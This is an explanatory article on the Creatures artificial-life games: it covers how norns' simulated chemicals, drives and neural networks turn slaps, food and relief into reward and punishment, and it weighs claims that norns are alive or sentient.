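# Artificial-life games with simulated drives, hormones and pain signals: how their creatures work, whether they show signs of valence, and how their abuse was received

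## What are artificial-life games, and what would it mean for their creatures to feel pain?

Artificial-life games are computer games whose characters run on simulated biology. The name comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers build software and robots with some of the properties of living things. The best documented is *Creatures*, which the British programmer Steve Grand designed at Millennium Interactive, a developer in Cambridge. It went on sale in Britain in November 1996. Its animals, the norns, have simulated body chemicals for hunger and pain, and the player can reward or punish them. To ask whether a norn could feel pain, we have to distinguish the several things people ordinarily call "pain", and also distinguish being alive from being able to feel.

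### Raising a norn

The player begins with a handful of eggs. Each hatches into a norn, a small, furry, two-legged animal with large eyes that lives in a flat landscape of plants, toys and lifts. In *Creatures*, their technical paper on the game, Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) describe how the mouse pointer turns into a human hand in this world. The player can use the hand to move objects, wave to catch a norn's attention, stroke it (which generates a reward signal) or slap it (which generates a punishment signal). The player can also type words to teach the norn a simple language of verbs and objects.

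According to *The Creatures are coming*, a pre-launch report in The Independent, owners had to grow plants for their norns and keep them away from poisonous toadstools, and a norn that ate too little would starve. The report gave the longest lifespan as 40 hours of running time. Norns became interested in the opposite sex after four to six hours, and females laid eggs after a two-hour pregnancy. The young inherited a mixture of their parents' simulated genes, with occasional mutations, so players could breed for traits they liked. Players could also e-mail norns to one another.

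CyberLife, the company that grew out of Millennium's work on *Creatures*, claimed sales of 300,000 copies of the game by August 1997. Estimates for mid-1998 were about 500,000, and Times Higher Education gave 600,000 around the time *Creatures 2* came out that autumn. *Creatures 3* followed in 1999, and *Docking Station*, an add-on that let norns travel between players' computers over the internet, came out in 2001. The series also included two simpler games for children. The studio, by then called Creature Labs, closed in 2003, but new owners have kept the games on sale.

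### What the designers wrote and what they left to the norn

In most games, a programmer writes explicit rules for how an animal behaves, such as a rule that a deer runs off when the player comes within ten paces. Grand worked at a lower level. He told Salon in an interview (*The emotional machine*, 2002) that he had programmed the rules for a nerve cell, a chemical reaction and a gene, then built a large network of these parts. The norn's behaviour comes from this network, which changes as the norn learns.

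Other products of the time used the label "artificial life" more loosely. *Dogz* and *Catz*, for example, were animated on-screen pets that owners could train to do simple tricks. Grand and colleagues pointed out that these pets had neither a genetically encoded neural network nor an artificial biochemistry.

Still, norns differ from scripted animals only in degree. A norn's network chooses among sixteen possible actions, such as walking west or activating the object in front of it, and each choice triggers a script that the designers wrote. Food and toys have scripts too. Toby Simpson, the game's producer, told The Independent that the team had not specifically programmed any of the norns' behavioural traits. This is a fair description of when a norn eats and what it comes to avoid, but less so of the act of eating or the punishing effect of a slap, both of which the designers set in advance.

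### From drives to feelings

A *drive* is an internal variable that rises with need and that the creature learns to lower. Hunger, for example, rises when a norn has not eaten and falls when it eats. Pain works the same way in this game. Grand and colleagues list "the drive to avoid pain" alongside the drive to reduce hunger, and represent each by the concentration of a simulated chemical. Saying that a norn is in pain therefore means at least that the concentration representing pain is high, but whether it means anything more is disputed.

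*Homeostasis* means keeping internal variables within the range a system needs to function. The human body regulates its temperature by sweating and shivering. In *Creatures*, a norn can use a shower, which may lower both its hotness and its coldness and so return its temperature to normal. This kind of regulation is common in machines. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, but few people would say it feels bad when the room gets cold.

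*Nociception* is the detection and signalling of damage. In humans it normally accompanies pain, but it can occur without it. During an operation under general anaesthetic, a patient's nerves still respond to the knife and the heart may beat faster, while the patient feels nothing. Writers on *Creatures* tended to move from describing nociception to describing pain without noticing. Patel (1997), in *This life*, for example, described a norn that walks too near a flame. Chemicals enter its bloodstream and affect its nervous system, and it then has to "reason" how to reduce the pain. The release of chemicals simulates nociception, but nothing in the description supports the further claim that the norn is in pain. "Reason" also overstates what the norn does, given that Grand and colleagues called their learning mechanism "primitively Behaviorist", meaning that it works by strengthening and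 weakening responses.

*Valence*, the goodness or badness of a mental state for the one who has it, would turn a damage signal into pain in the sense that matters here. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether language models have valenced states. The paper's examples of such states include pains, moods, hunger, nausea, boredom and the enjoyment of a joke. These have little in common except that each is pleasant or unpleasant to be in. They also affect behavior, so a person in mild pain acts differently from one who is in agony or overjoyed.

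Since valence has these effects, one can ask about the effects alone. A state has *functional valence* if it does the work of a good or bad feeling, whether or not the creature consciously experiences it. *Felt valence* is the experience itself, the hurting of the hurt. Suppose that a slap makes a norn break off what it is doing and leaves it less likely to do the same thing again. That is part of the work that pain does in people, and it counts towards functional valence. It leaves open whether the slap hurts. (Some philosophers hold that the right functional organisation would itself produce consciousness. Williams allows for this by using "functional valence" only for those parts of the role that do not themselves make a state conscious.)

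Human pain draws attention, worsens mood, affects memory and changes plans, and it is hard to say how many of these effects a state must have to count as valenced. Some may be essential to valence and others peculiar to humans, and Williams does not claim to know which are which. If a state only has to discourage the behaviour that led to it, a norn's punishment signal easily qualifies, as would the signals in a good deal of ordinary learning software. A longer list of requirements would be much harder for so small a system to meet.

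*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that yelps when someone treads on its paw is, on almost any view, sentient. Many philosophers hold that sentience is enough to give a being interests that others ought to take into account, which is why it matters morally whether norns are sentient. On Williams's account, a being must have functional valence to be sentient, but having it is not enough, so finding it in norns would not show that they are sentient.

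### How an indicator works as evidence

Nobody can observe felt valence in another creature directly, so researchers look for *indicators*, features that some theory or body of evidence links to sentience. An indicator works much as a symptom does in medicine. What matters is how much more likely the feature is in a creature that feels than in one that does not. Probability theory has a rule for this:

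odds of sentience afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the feature if sentient ÷ chance of the feature if not)

As an invented example, suppose someone puts the odds that an animal is sentient at 1 to 99, then learns that it has a feature three times as likely in sentient animals as in others. The odds become 3 to 99, a probability of just under 3 per cent. If the feature is equally likely in both groups, the odds do not change. One cannot simply multiply the effects of several indicators that stem from the same cause, because the others add little once the first is known.

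The rule explains why a creature's appearance is weaker evidence of feeling in a game than in the wild. Mark Frauenfelder, a journalist who covered the game in the 1990s, recalls in The Magnet's *The Norn Torturer* that a well-treated norn smiled and moved about with energy, while a neglected one looked miserable. Artists drew that miserable face to show neglect, and players would see it whether or not the norn felt anything. Grand told Salon that he had deliberately made it easy for people to anthropomorphise the norns and care about them, whereas nobody designs a wild animal's limp. The norn's network selects its expressions, so its face gives some evidence of functional valence, but hardly any of felt valence.

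Grand and colleagues reported norns that seemed to cooperate in playing with a ball, and chases that looked like the result of "unrequited love". They similarly cautioned that it was very difficult to tell how much of this was genuine and how much the observer supplied.

### What people claimed at the time: alive, or conscious?

Most of the early argument about norns was about whether they were alive, and feeling came up only in passing. The makers made different claims. Simpson, the producer, told The Independent, "It's life." Millennium had asked Dave Cliff, an artificial-life researcher at the University of Sussex, to look into the claim. Cliff said that he did not believe it at first, but the norns' neural network changed his mind, and he joined the project as a consultant. In the paper they then wrote together, Cliff, Grand and Malhotra were more careful than Simpson. They thought that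 one could plausibly argue that norns were "strong" artificial life, meaning actual instances of life, but they noted that the conditions for life are philosophically difficult to list and wrote that "we do not claim here that the creatures are alive".

The developers, however, wrote in their brochure that the player must teach norns well "Because they are alive", as quoted in *Nine hours to live in Eden* (Sharples, 1998), a review of *Creatures 2*.

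Grand himself moved towards the bolder position, or at least grew readier to state it. In 1997 he asked players on a newsgroup whether they thought norns were alive. He wrote that he had meant to make them "real living things, or as near to it as I could get", but called his views on the subject complex (message reposted by nornagon in *are they alive*). By 2000 he was "happy to call them alive" ("God of the Norns", *New Scientist*, 1 April 2000, quoted on Stanford University's web page about the game, *Creatures*). He reasoned that we could describe any self-reproducing or metabolic system as alive, and that norns were both. Two years later he gave Salon a different working definition, under which any system that manages to persist by adapting is alive.

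In the same interview he distinguished between being alive and being conscious, a distinction that much of the publicity had blurred. He did not mind suggesting that norns were alive, he said, "but they're certainly not conscious". He thought they reacted to their surroundings but could not think ahead or imagine anything. His testimony is important because he knew the design best, but the reason he gave is weaker than his conclusion. Much of human mental life may well require foresight and imagination, but it is less clear that a creature needs them to be hurt, since doctors treat pain in newborn babies, who do not plan.

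By contrast, the biologist Richard Dawkins called norns "enchanting, irresistible, quasi-conscious little pets", according to Frauenfelder, in a phrase that has often been repeated. Frauenfelder gives no publication or date for the quotation, so its original context is uncertain. Dawkins was praising a game he had enjoyed, and "quasi-" could mean nearly conscious or only seemingly so. Sharples used a similar phrase, "quasi-sentient pet", to describe what it was like to watch an egg hatch. Neither phrase comes with an argument that norns felt anything.

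The philosopher Mike Wheeler came closer to an argument in 1997. He told Patel that if we settled on a definition of life, found that artificial creatures met it, and saw no interesting difference between them and biological forms, we would have to grant them whatever moral rights we grant to animals. His conclusion depends mostly on the third condition. People grant rights to some animals but not to moss, which is also alive, and the usual explanation is that those animals can suffer.

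Grand's two marks of life do not help to decide which creatures can suffer. Self-reproduction distinguishes a bacterium from a pebble, but organisms reproduce whether or not they can feel. Nor is it necessary for feeling, since mules can feel pain and are almost always sterile.

Metabolism is a harder case. Every creature we know to be sentient has one, and some theories tie feeling closely to the upkeep of a living body, but bacteria and grass have metabolisms too. It is also doubtful whether norns have one in the relevant sense. Wheeler, speaking of artificial life in general, said that he did not yet see an internal energy-budgeting system that maintains the body. *Creatures* does include reactions that turn starch into glucose and glucose into energy, but Grand and colleagues listed this among the systems that a digital organism does not need and that they had added because the public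 would expect them. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected in 2003 that a norn's metabolism controls its behaviour but does not build or maintain its physical form. Norns die when they run out of energy because the designers made that a rule of the game.

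## How does a norn's simulated body produce hunger, pain, reward and punishment?

*Creatures* represents a norn's body as a set of numbers, which it updates as it runs. Some of the numbers stand for chemicals in the norn's bloodstream, including separate ones for hunger, pain, reward and punishment. The arithmetic connecting them is simple enough to do by hand.

Grand and colleagues described this chemistry in their 1996 paper but gave few amounts. Most of the amounts below come from players who opened norns' genes in editing programs and published listings of them. The listings copy the game's data, so they are good evidence of what a gene contains. The players' explanations of how the genes work together are less certain.

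### Chemicals, emitters, reactions and receptors

A *chemical* in the game is an identifying number from 0 to 255, paired with a number for its current concentration. It has no inherent properties, so even the chemical called glucose does nothing until a gene connects it to something. The player-written Creatures Wiki gives the same account.

An *emitter* monitors a value elsewhere in the simulation, such as the output of a sense or the activity of a nerve cell, and adjusts its release of a chemical when that value changes. The player's notes in *seven genetic mutations* (2015) list an emitter that monitors whether the norn is asleep. Its setting is inverted, so it releases a chemical called "need for pleasure" while the norn is awake.

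A *reaction* turns chemicals into other chemicals. Its general form is:

iA + jB → kC + lD

The capital letters stand for chemicals and the small letters for proportions. Only A is compulsory, so a reaction can fuse two chemicals into one or let a single chemical decay to nothing. A chemical can also act as a catalyst, which changes another chemical but remains unchanged. The designers did not allow reactions that create chemicals from nothing. Each reaction has its own rate and runs faster when more of its ingredients are present, so the level of a decaying chemical falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

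A *receptor* does the reverse of an emitter. It reads a chemical's concentration and sets a value in the brain or body accordingly. For example, one receptor passes the level of the sleepiness chemical to the brain, where it becomes the sleepiness drive.

Genes specify every emitter, reaction and receptor. The first norns had about 320 genes, including those for the brain and for appearance. Each gene has a switch-on time, so a norn's chemistry can change at puberty. Mutation can give a young norn a chemical reaction that neither parent had.

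### From a slap to a punishment signal

The first game gave norns thirteen drives: pain, hunger, coldness, hotness, tiredness, sleepiness, loneliness, crowdedness, fear, boredom, anger, sex drive and the need for pleasure. Events in the world mostly change the drive chemicals through two further sets of chemicals, the *drive raisers* and *drive reducers*. Grand and colleagues give the reactions as:

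drive raiser → drive + punishment

drive reducer + drive → reward

In the first reaction, a raiser breaks down into its drive and some punishment chemical. In the second, a reducer combines with the drive, uses it up and leaves reward chemical behind. The reducer needs some of the drive to react with, so a hunger reducer produces no reward if the norn has no hunger.

According to the official manual for *Creatures 2*, a player slaps a norn by moving the hand over its bottom until a small red devil appears, then clicking. The program looks up the gene for being slapped, which lists the chemicals to release. One of them is the pain raiser, which breaks down into the chemicals pain and punishment. A receptor passes the new level of pain to the brain as a drive. The punishment chemical acts on connections in the brain and makes the norn less likely to repeat what it was just doing.

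The published listings used here don't give amounts for a slap, but *Begin at the Beginning, Again* (2011), a player's blog post, gives them for other events. A norn that walks into a wall receives 25 units of pain raiser, which become 25 units of pain and 25 of punishment at the standard one-to-one ratio. According to the post, slaps make all norns frightened and angry, by default more frightened than angry.

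According to the same post, a pat from the player's hand releases 64 units of the reducer for the need for pleasure, 16 of pain reducer, 16 of loneliness reducer and 16 of reward itself. A norn with no drives to reduce would therefore still receive 16 units of reward. This differs from the 1996 paper, in which events produce reward or punishment only through changes in drives. The slap may also produce punishment directly. According to a short Creatures Wiki entry, a blow from another creature causes pain, while a blow from the hand causes pain and punishment. Since any pain raiser should produce punishment, the entry makes most sense if the hand adds some directly, but it gives no amounts and the wiki is the only source for the distinction.

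A norn's body produces the punishment chemical only while the raiser is breaking down, which is when the drive is rising. If a norn's pain stays high, it continues to influence the norn's choices but produces no further punishment. Human pain both troubles a person now and teaches them what to avoid, while a norn uses separate chemicals for these two functions.

An ordinary norn can also grow hungry without receiving any punishment chemical. When it converts stored energy back into sugar, the reaction produces hunger directly, with no raiser involved. The gene listing in a second post on the same blog, *Genetics Discussion* (2011), includes this reaction, although the post says ordinary norns are punished whenever a drive increases.

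### Why the same meal can reward or punish

To see how the two reactions combine, suppose a food releases 60 units of hunger reducer and 20 units of sleepiness raiser when eaten, and both reactions run at the standard one-to-one ratio.

If a norn with a hunger of 100 eats the food, all 60 units of the hunger reducer react. Its hunger falls to 40 and it gets 60 units of reward, along with 20 units of punishment from the sleepiness raiser. If a norn with a hunger of 10 eats the same food, only 10 units of the reducer can react. It gets 10 units of reward and the same 20 of punishment, so the food punishes it more than it rewards it. This example assumes that the unused reducer decays without further effect.

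Grand and colleagues wrote that this is why norns "learn to eat when hungry but not when full". The shower in their paper makes a norn sleepier, but it may also relieve tiredness, heat or cold. A hot, tired norn would get more reward than punishment from it, while a rested norn at the right temperature would get only the punishment.

The result depends on the genes as well as on the norn's needs. *Begin at the Beginning, Again* describes Wood Norns, a breed made by a player, which get two units of reward for each unit of relief. *Genetics Discussion* describes Forest Norns, an official breed, which receive no punishment when a raiser increases their hunger, tiredness, sleepiness, boredom or need for pleasure. If everything else works in the standard way, the invented meal comes out as follows:

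| Breed | Hunger before eating | Reward | Punishment | Reward minus punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Standard | 10 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Wood Norn | 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Wood Norn | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Forest Norn | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Forest Norn | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A Forest Norn would never learn to refuse this food, because a nearly full norn's only reason to refuse it was the punishment that came with sleepiness.

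### Drive reduction as a theory of reward

The idea behind the two reactions is *drive-reduction theory*, which the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a need, in this theory, as a departure from the body's best internal state, and a drive as what links that need to behaviour that might meet it. Hull thought animals learn largely because some of their actions reduce a drive.

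*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) discusses several later experiments that count against the theory. Animals do not find food rewarding when it enters through a vein, although it reduces their need as much as food they eat. They are also drawn to saccharin, which has no calories. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Only the animals that could taste the water took to the yellow key.

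Keramati and Gutkin kept Hull's central idea and proposed that the animal estimates from taste how much a food or drink will help. They wrote their theory in the terms of *reinforcement learning*, the study of how an agent can learn from a numerical reward. In most work of this kind the designer simply chooses what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin derived it from the state of the body. First they defined the drive, D, as the distance of the body's variables from their set points:

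D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H is the body's current state, made up of the levels h₁, h₂ and so on, and each starred value is the set point for that level. The modeller chooses n and m. If both are 1, D is the sum of the separate deviations. If both are 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. Reward is then the drop in drive that an outcome K brings about:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

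The standard norn fits a simple version of this formula, in which every ideal level is zero and n and m are both 1, so D is the sum of the norn's drives. The invented meal lowers hunger by 60 and raises sleepiness by 20, so D falls by 40, which equals the first norn's reward minus its punishment. For the second norn, D rises by 10, so the formula gives a reward of −10, which also matches the table.

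Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give a version in which each deviation has its own weight. They also describe how other researchers used such sums. A learning robot that Gadanho and Hallam built in the late 1990s had a "hunger" that rose when it lacked resources and a "pain" that rose when it hit things. Some later designers subtracted the total drive from a constant and called the result well-being, or treated its rises and falls as happiness and unhappiness, though using the word "happiness" instead of "reward" did not change the sum.

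Norns depart from the full theory in several ways, starting with how they respond to excess. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, drinking past the set point is punishing because it moves the body away from its ideal state. A norn's hunger cannot fall below zero, so surplus food is useless but not punishing, unless it has an unpleasant side effect. For temperature, the designers used two drives, one for being too hot and one for being too cold.

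Keramati and Gutkin also make n larger than m, and both larger than 1, so that the same relief is more rewarding to an animal in greater need. For a single need with n at 4 and m at 2, D is the square of the deviation. Ten units of food then give a reward of 1,900 to an animal that is 100 units short (100² − 90²), but only 900 to one that is 50 units short. Experiments support this, since rats press a lever more times for food the longer they have gone without it. A standard norn's chemistry distinguishes hungry from full, but ten units of hunger reducer give ten units of reward whether the norn is 100 units short or 50.

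In the theory, one need can also reduce the value of meeting another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals. The norns' reward reactions do not affect each other in this way, so a starving norn gets the full reward for relieving its boredom.

Wood Norns do not fit the formula at all. If a Wood Norn's hunger rises by 10 through a raiser and then falls by 10, it receives 10 units of punishment and 20 of reward. This leaves a surplus of 10 units of reward, although its hunger is back where it started. If reward measured distance from a set point, the total would be zero.

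Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it values sooner rewards more than later ones. They compare this to an hour's walk between two points on a hill by someone who wants to spend as little time as possible high up. If early minutes count for more, the best plan is to go straight down and stay there. If all minutes count equally, every climb cancels a descent, so the route doesn't affect the total reward. Norns do not add up future rewards in this way, so the proof does not show that learning from reward will keep a norn healthy.

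The variables also differ in purpose. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses the same theory, requires them to be fundamental to the agent's ability to survive and function. In the first game, a norn's life depended almost entirely on its stored energy, and genes linked hunger to that store. But boredom or loneliness could stay high without endangering the norn's life.

### Hormones, metabolism, poisons and illness

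The same four kinds of part produce the rest of the norn's body. Some chemicals act as hormones, carrying a message from one part of the body to another. For example, a receptor in the reproductive system makes a female fertile when her oestrogen level is high. In the standard genome adrenaline only decays, but in Forest Norns it also destroys a chemical that measures how much of the norn's life is left, so frequently stressed norns die sooner.

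The Ron Norns, another official breed, have the most elaborate hormonal system in the 2011 posts. When something approaches a Ron Norn, its body releases 31 units of a chemical called turnase, which turns fear into anger. If the norn bumps into a wall, its body releases 127 units, so a cornered norn becomes angry much faster. When the norn retreats, it releases 127 units of collapsase, which turns anger back into fear. Other genes reward an angry norn for hitting out and a frightened one for running away. The player who listed these genes suspected that they favoured fighting, and reported that the only norn on the blog that clearly tended to flee had none of the genes for fighting.

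A norn's body turns each unit of starch from food into two of glucose, and every three units of glucose into one of glycogen, its long-term store of energy. In the standard genome, making glycogen also releases a unit of hunger reducer. When the body needs energy, a unit of glycogen turns back into three of glucose and adds a unit of hunger. Hunger therefore depends on how much energy has gone into and out of the store, and on anything else that has raised or lowered it, so it may not match the amount of glycogen left. Forest Norns have a receptor that detects the level of glycogen and an emitter that releases hunger when that level is low, so their hunger reflects the store more directly.

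This arrangement partly separates relief from nourishment. Eating can release a hunger reducer at once, before the norn has digested any starch, and the reward follows almost immediately. The norn's hunger falls as soon as the reducer reacts, even if the food contained nothing useful, so some foods can mislead it. Keramati and Gutkin's animals also get their reward before digestion, but that reward is based on an estimate, and their actual need falls only when the food takes effect.

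Norns can take in toxins from plants or from simulated bacteria. The bacteria can mutate and evolve, and they carry *antigens*, chemicals that cause the norn's body to produce *antibodies*. According to the *Creatures 2* manual, sick norns may cough, sneeze or run a fever, and sneezing spreads disease quickly. Antibodies can also do harm. A player's gene listing in *the most boring colortrue creature ever* (2021), apparently from *Creatures 3*, includes a receptor that injures one of the norn's organs in proportion to the level of one antibody. These processes need not affect the pain drive, and a toxin raises pain only if a gene connects the two.

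### What Creatures 2 and 3 changed

Norns in *Creatures 2* had more than 550 genes, and the game's manual claimed that they contained "the same chemicals and organs" as a real animal. The organs were new, and each had its own life force and could be damaged separately, so a norn's survival no longer depended almost entirely on its glycogen. The designers also made digestion more complicated and added drives for thirst, suffocation, injury and stress. Injury and pain were now separate conditions, each with its own symbol on the screen.

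The manual told players that a newborn norn "will feel pain, feel scared, bored and hungry". It also described the Science Kit, which let players inject any amount of any chemical once they had unlocked its advanced features. Players could therefore separate pain from punishment, which normally occur together. Injecting the pain chemical would raise the pain drive without producing punishment, because it bypasses the raiser. Injecting punishment would change what the norn learned without changing its pain.

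It was also easier to make mistakes in designing the larger body. According to Creatures Wiki, players complained that some norns could not be taught to eat or soon forgot how, and that females lost the ability to reproduce. Players called the loss of learning "One Hour Stupidity Syndrome". The blog *Begin at the Beginning, Again* independently describes the syndrome and attributes it to genetic bugs. CyberLife released a corrected set of genes, but the blog reports that most players still preferred genes written by other players.

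There is less evidence about *Creatures 3*. The 2021 listing has organs that group chemical reactions and affect their speed. Its settings include fractions such as 0.231, while the earlier listings have whole numbers. If the listing is from *Creatures 3*, the designers kept the organs and allowed finer adjustments.

### When relief from cold punishes

In July 2021 a player of one of the later games compared the genes of a newborn norn called Grelod with the standard set and found a mutation in the reaction for relief from cold. The two versions were:

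Standard: 3 coldness reducer + 3 coldness → 1 reward

Grelod: 3 coldness reducer + 3 coldness → 1 punishment

When Grelod is cold and finds somewhere warm, her coldness still falls normally. But the fall now produces punishment, so she should learn to avoid whatever warmed her. The player predicted this from the gene and did not report testing her behaviour.

Grelod's sister Halla had a different fault. Norns normally have an emitter that releases the crowdedness chemical when too many other creatures are around. Halla's monitored the light level instead, so the player expected her to feel crowded in bright places and prefer the dark. *seven genetic mutations* reports a similar change, in which the emitter that normally releases the need for pleasure while a norn is awake released hunger instead.

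In each case the chemical kept its name, but a gene changed what produced it or what it produced. Chemical names can be misleading even in an unmutated norn. For example, the chemical called "reward echo" appears alongside reward and lingers after reward has gone, which makes it easier to plot on a graph, but according to *seven genetic mutations* it plays no part in learning.

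## How does a norn's neural network learn from reward and punishment?

The reward and punishment chemicals act on a neural network, a set of simple connected units called neurons or cells. Each cell has a numerical activity level and sends a signal to other cells when that level passes a threshold. The *weight* of a connection determines how much of the signal gets through, and a norn learns by changing these weights.

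Grand and colleagues gave the first norns brains of about 1,000 cells, in nine groups called lobes, with roughly 5,000 connections. Zucconi, in an article accompanying the documentary *The AI of Creatures*, counts 952. A home computer of 1996 had to run up to ten of these brains at once. By the designers' figures, each cell in a world of ten creatures was updated about twice a second.

### From seeing food to eating it

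Suppose a hungry norn has a ball and a carrot in view. The program activates a cell for each class of object in the norn's line of sight, without simulating light or an image on the retina. According to Zucconi, there are 26 classes, such as food, small toys and grendels (the game's aggressive second species).

The signals pass to the attention lobe, where each cell adds up the strength and frequency of the signals from its class. A noisy toy produces a stronger signal than a quiet one, and a player can make the food cell more active by typing the word for food. Active cells suppress one another until one class dominates. The norn then looks at the winning object and directs any action at it. According to Zucconi, hunger does not affect this step, so a hungry norn may well look at the ball.

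When a norn looks at a carrot, its perception lobe collects everything that can influence what the norn does next, about 128 inputs. These include the level of each drive, the class of the object it is looking at and any verb the player has typed. They also include twenty general signals, such as whether the norn has just been slapped, is near a wall or is facing something that is approaching.

The 640 cells of the concept lobe detect combinations of these inputs. Each cell has one to four inputs and becomes active only when all of them are active. One cell might respond to food alone, and another to hunger together with food within reach. Zucconi and Creatures Wiki both give the maximum as three inputs. The paper came out before the game, so the norns that went on sale may have been slightly simpler. According to Zucconi, the original genes allow each concept cell only one drive, so no cell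 can detect hunger and fear together. The two drives can only add to or offset each other at the next stage.

That stage is the decision lobe. It has sixteen cells, one for each possible action, although Zucconi's table lists actions for only twelve. The actions are very general. For example, "push" makes a norn eat if it is looking at food, mate if looking at another norn, and go up if looking at a lift. Each decision cell typically has 128 *excitatory* connections, which raise its activity, and 128 *inhibitory* ones, which lower it. If all sixteen cells have this many, they have 4,096 connections in total, which is most of the connections in the brain.

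A decision cell adds up its excitatory signals, subtracts its inhibitory ones and combines the result with any activity left from the moment before. The game then carries out the action of the strongest cell. As an example with invented numbers and no leftover activity, suppose "push" receives 75 from its excitatory connections and loses 20 to an inhibitory one, which leaves 55. If "run away" is at 40 and everything else is lower, the norn eats the carrot.

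Several concept cells can contribute to one decision. The post *seven genetic mutations* gives the example of a hungry norn that has food nearby but also a high sex drive and a possible mate. It describes a mutation that seems to let only the most active concept cell through, so that a single combination would determine what the norn does, though the player who wrote the post was unsure of this reading.

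### How a late reward finds the right connection

Food, warmth and a pat from the player all produce the same reward chemical, so its presence doesn't show which of them occurred. The chemical also arrives after the action that led to it. The network therefore needs a way to change only the connections involved in that action.

Grand and colleagues solved this by giving each connection a *susceptibility*, a number for how easily reward or punishment can change it. The number rises whenever the connection carries a signal to the decision cell whose action is under way, then fades exponentially. For example, if susceptibility halved at every step, a punishment that would raise a weight by 40 if it came immediately would raise it by 20 if it came one step late and by 5 if it came three steps late.

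This method depends entirely on timing. If a norn hits another norn and then starts walking west, a slap that the player meant as punishment for the hitting will discourage the walking more. Relief also makes whatever the norn is doing at the time more likely, whether or not that action caused the relief.

According to the designers' paper, reward strengthens excitatory connections and punishment strengthens inhibitory ones. Zucconi instead writes that a bad outcome weakens the connections that led to it, and Creatures Wiki describes a single strength that reward increases and punishment decreases. With a single strength, a punishment would erase part of what an earlier reward had taught. With separate connections, a norn that has often eaten a food safely and then suffers from it has both a strong push towards the food and a new push away from it, and what it does depends on the balance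 between them. The paper's version is more likely to be right for the first game, because the designers wrote it and the rule that Zucconi quotes from the norns' genes also subtracts the inhibitory inputs.

### A strong aversion that mostly fades

Every connection has two weights. The *short-term weight* determines how much of a signal gets through, and it changes sharply when reward or punishment arrives. It then moves back towards the *long-term weight*, which moves towards the short-term weight much more slowly.

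In the earlier example, the norn's inhibitory connection was at 20. Suppose one punishment pushes its short-term weight to 60. At each step, the short-term weight then moves 20 per cent of the way towards the long-term weight, and the long-term weight moves 2 per cent of the way towards the short-term weight. These numbers are also invented.

| Steps since the punishment | Short-term weight | Long-term weight | Activity of "push" |
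|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 20.0 | 20.0 | 55.0 |
| 0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 20.8 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 40.9 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 48.3 |
| 20 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 51.1 |

Both weights settle near 23.6. This is the average of 60 and 20 with the 20 counted ten times, because the long-term weight moves a tenth as fast.

Right after the punishment, "push" falls to 15, below "run away" at 40, so the norn runs away. By the fifth step "push" is ahead again, and if nothing else has changed the norn will try the food once more. But a small part of the aversion remains, and each further punishment of the same size raises the level at which the weights settle by another 3.6. After five punishments that level is about 38, which leaves "push" at about 37, so the norn runs away even long after the last punishment.

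Grand and colleagues made the immediate reaction to punishment strong because most of what tempted the norn into the action is still present just afterwards. They made the lasting effect milder because the norn's first experience of a situation may be unusually bad.

### What happens when a norn meets something new

A norn's brain has 128 inputs, which can combine in about 11 million ways when taken up to four at a time, but only 640 concept cells to detect those combinations. The designers therefore made the brain keep only the combinations that turned out to matter. A concept cell starts with random connections and becomes attached to a combination that occurs in the norn's life. It stays attached as long as repeated reward or punishment maintains its connections. Unused connections weaken to nothing, which frees the cell to detect something else.

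The connections between concept cells and decision cells move in a similar way, because a decision cell with 256 connections cannot receive signals from all 640 concept cells. Grand and colleagues acknowledged several problems with this approach but thought it worked on the whole. They had also built a mechanism in which cells competed to represent a pattern, but switched it off because it caused trouble.

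Detecting small combinations lets a norn respond sensibly to things it has never met. For example, learning to run from approaching grendels will have changed the connections from several concept cells, perhaps one for "grendel and approaching" and another for "creature and approaching". When the norn first meets an approaching ettin, a member of another species in the series, the grendel cell is inactive but the other one fires, so the norn has some tendency to run.

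If approaching ettins brings reward, the norn can learn that they are an exception to the general rule. Reward strengthens the connections from a more specific cell, such as one for "ettin and approaching", along with those from the general cell. By design, specific cells should fire more strongly than general ones, and a connection should change in proportion to its signal. The exception can then outweigh the general rule for ettins, while the rule still applies to other creatures.

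The same mechanism can mislead a norn. Its sensory cells stand for classes of object, so a bad experience with one food counts to some extent against all food. *Peeking inside the mind of a norn* (2025), a player's blog post, says this was a problem in *Creatures 3* because new learning constantly overwrote old. A machine that dispensed fatty food along with pain could therefore confuse a norn about food in general. Players corrected this in a set of edited genes called Creatures Full of Edits, in which new experience adds to the old, so the norn responds to its average experience of food. If the post is right, the standard *Creatures 3* norn had lost much of the averaging that the long-term weight provided in the first game.

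### What the network lacks

Grand and colleagues wrote that their brain model "severely limits the range of cognitive functions which can arise". They noted that it learns in a behaviourist way and that a norn can consider only one object at a time. A norn can therefore, they wrote, have thoughts of the form "verb object", such as "push ball", but not "subject verb object", such as "the grendel pushes the ball". It also cannot weigh a carrot against a ball, because it can look at only one of them at a time.

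The paper describes no model of future outcomes, no separate estimate of value and no self-model, though it does not list everything that the design leaves out.

A norn's connection stores how well pushing has gone when the norn was hungry and near food. It does not store that the food disappeared, or that hunger was the drive that fell. The network therefore has no *model of future outcomes*, a representation of what an action leads to, and cannot predict what eating would do when the norn next faces food. This makes the norn's behaviour look more like habit than the pursuit of a goal.

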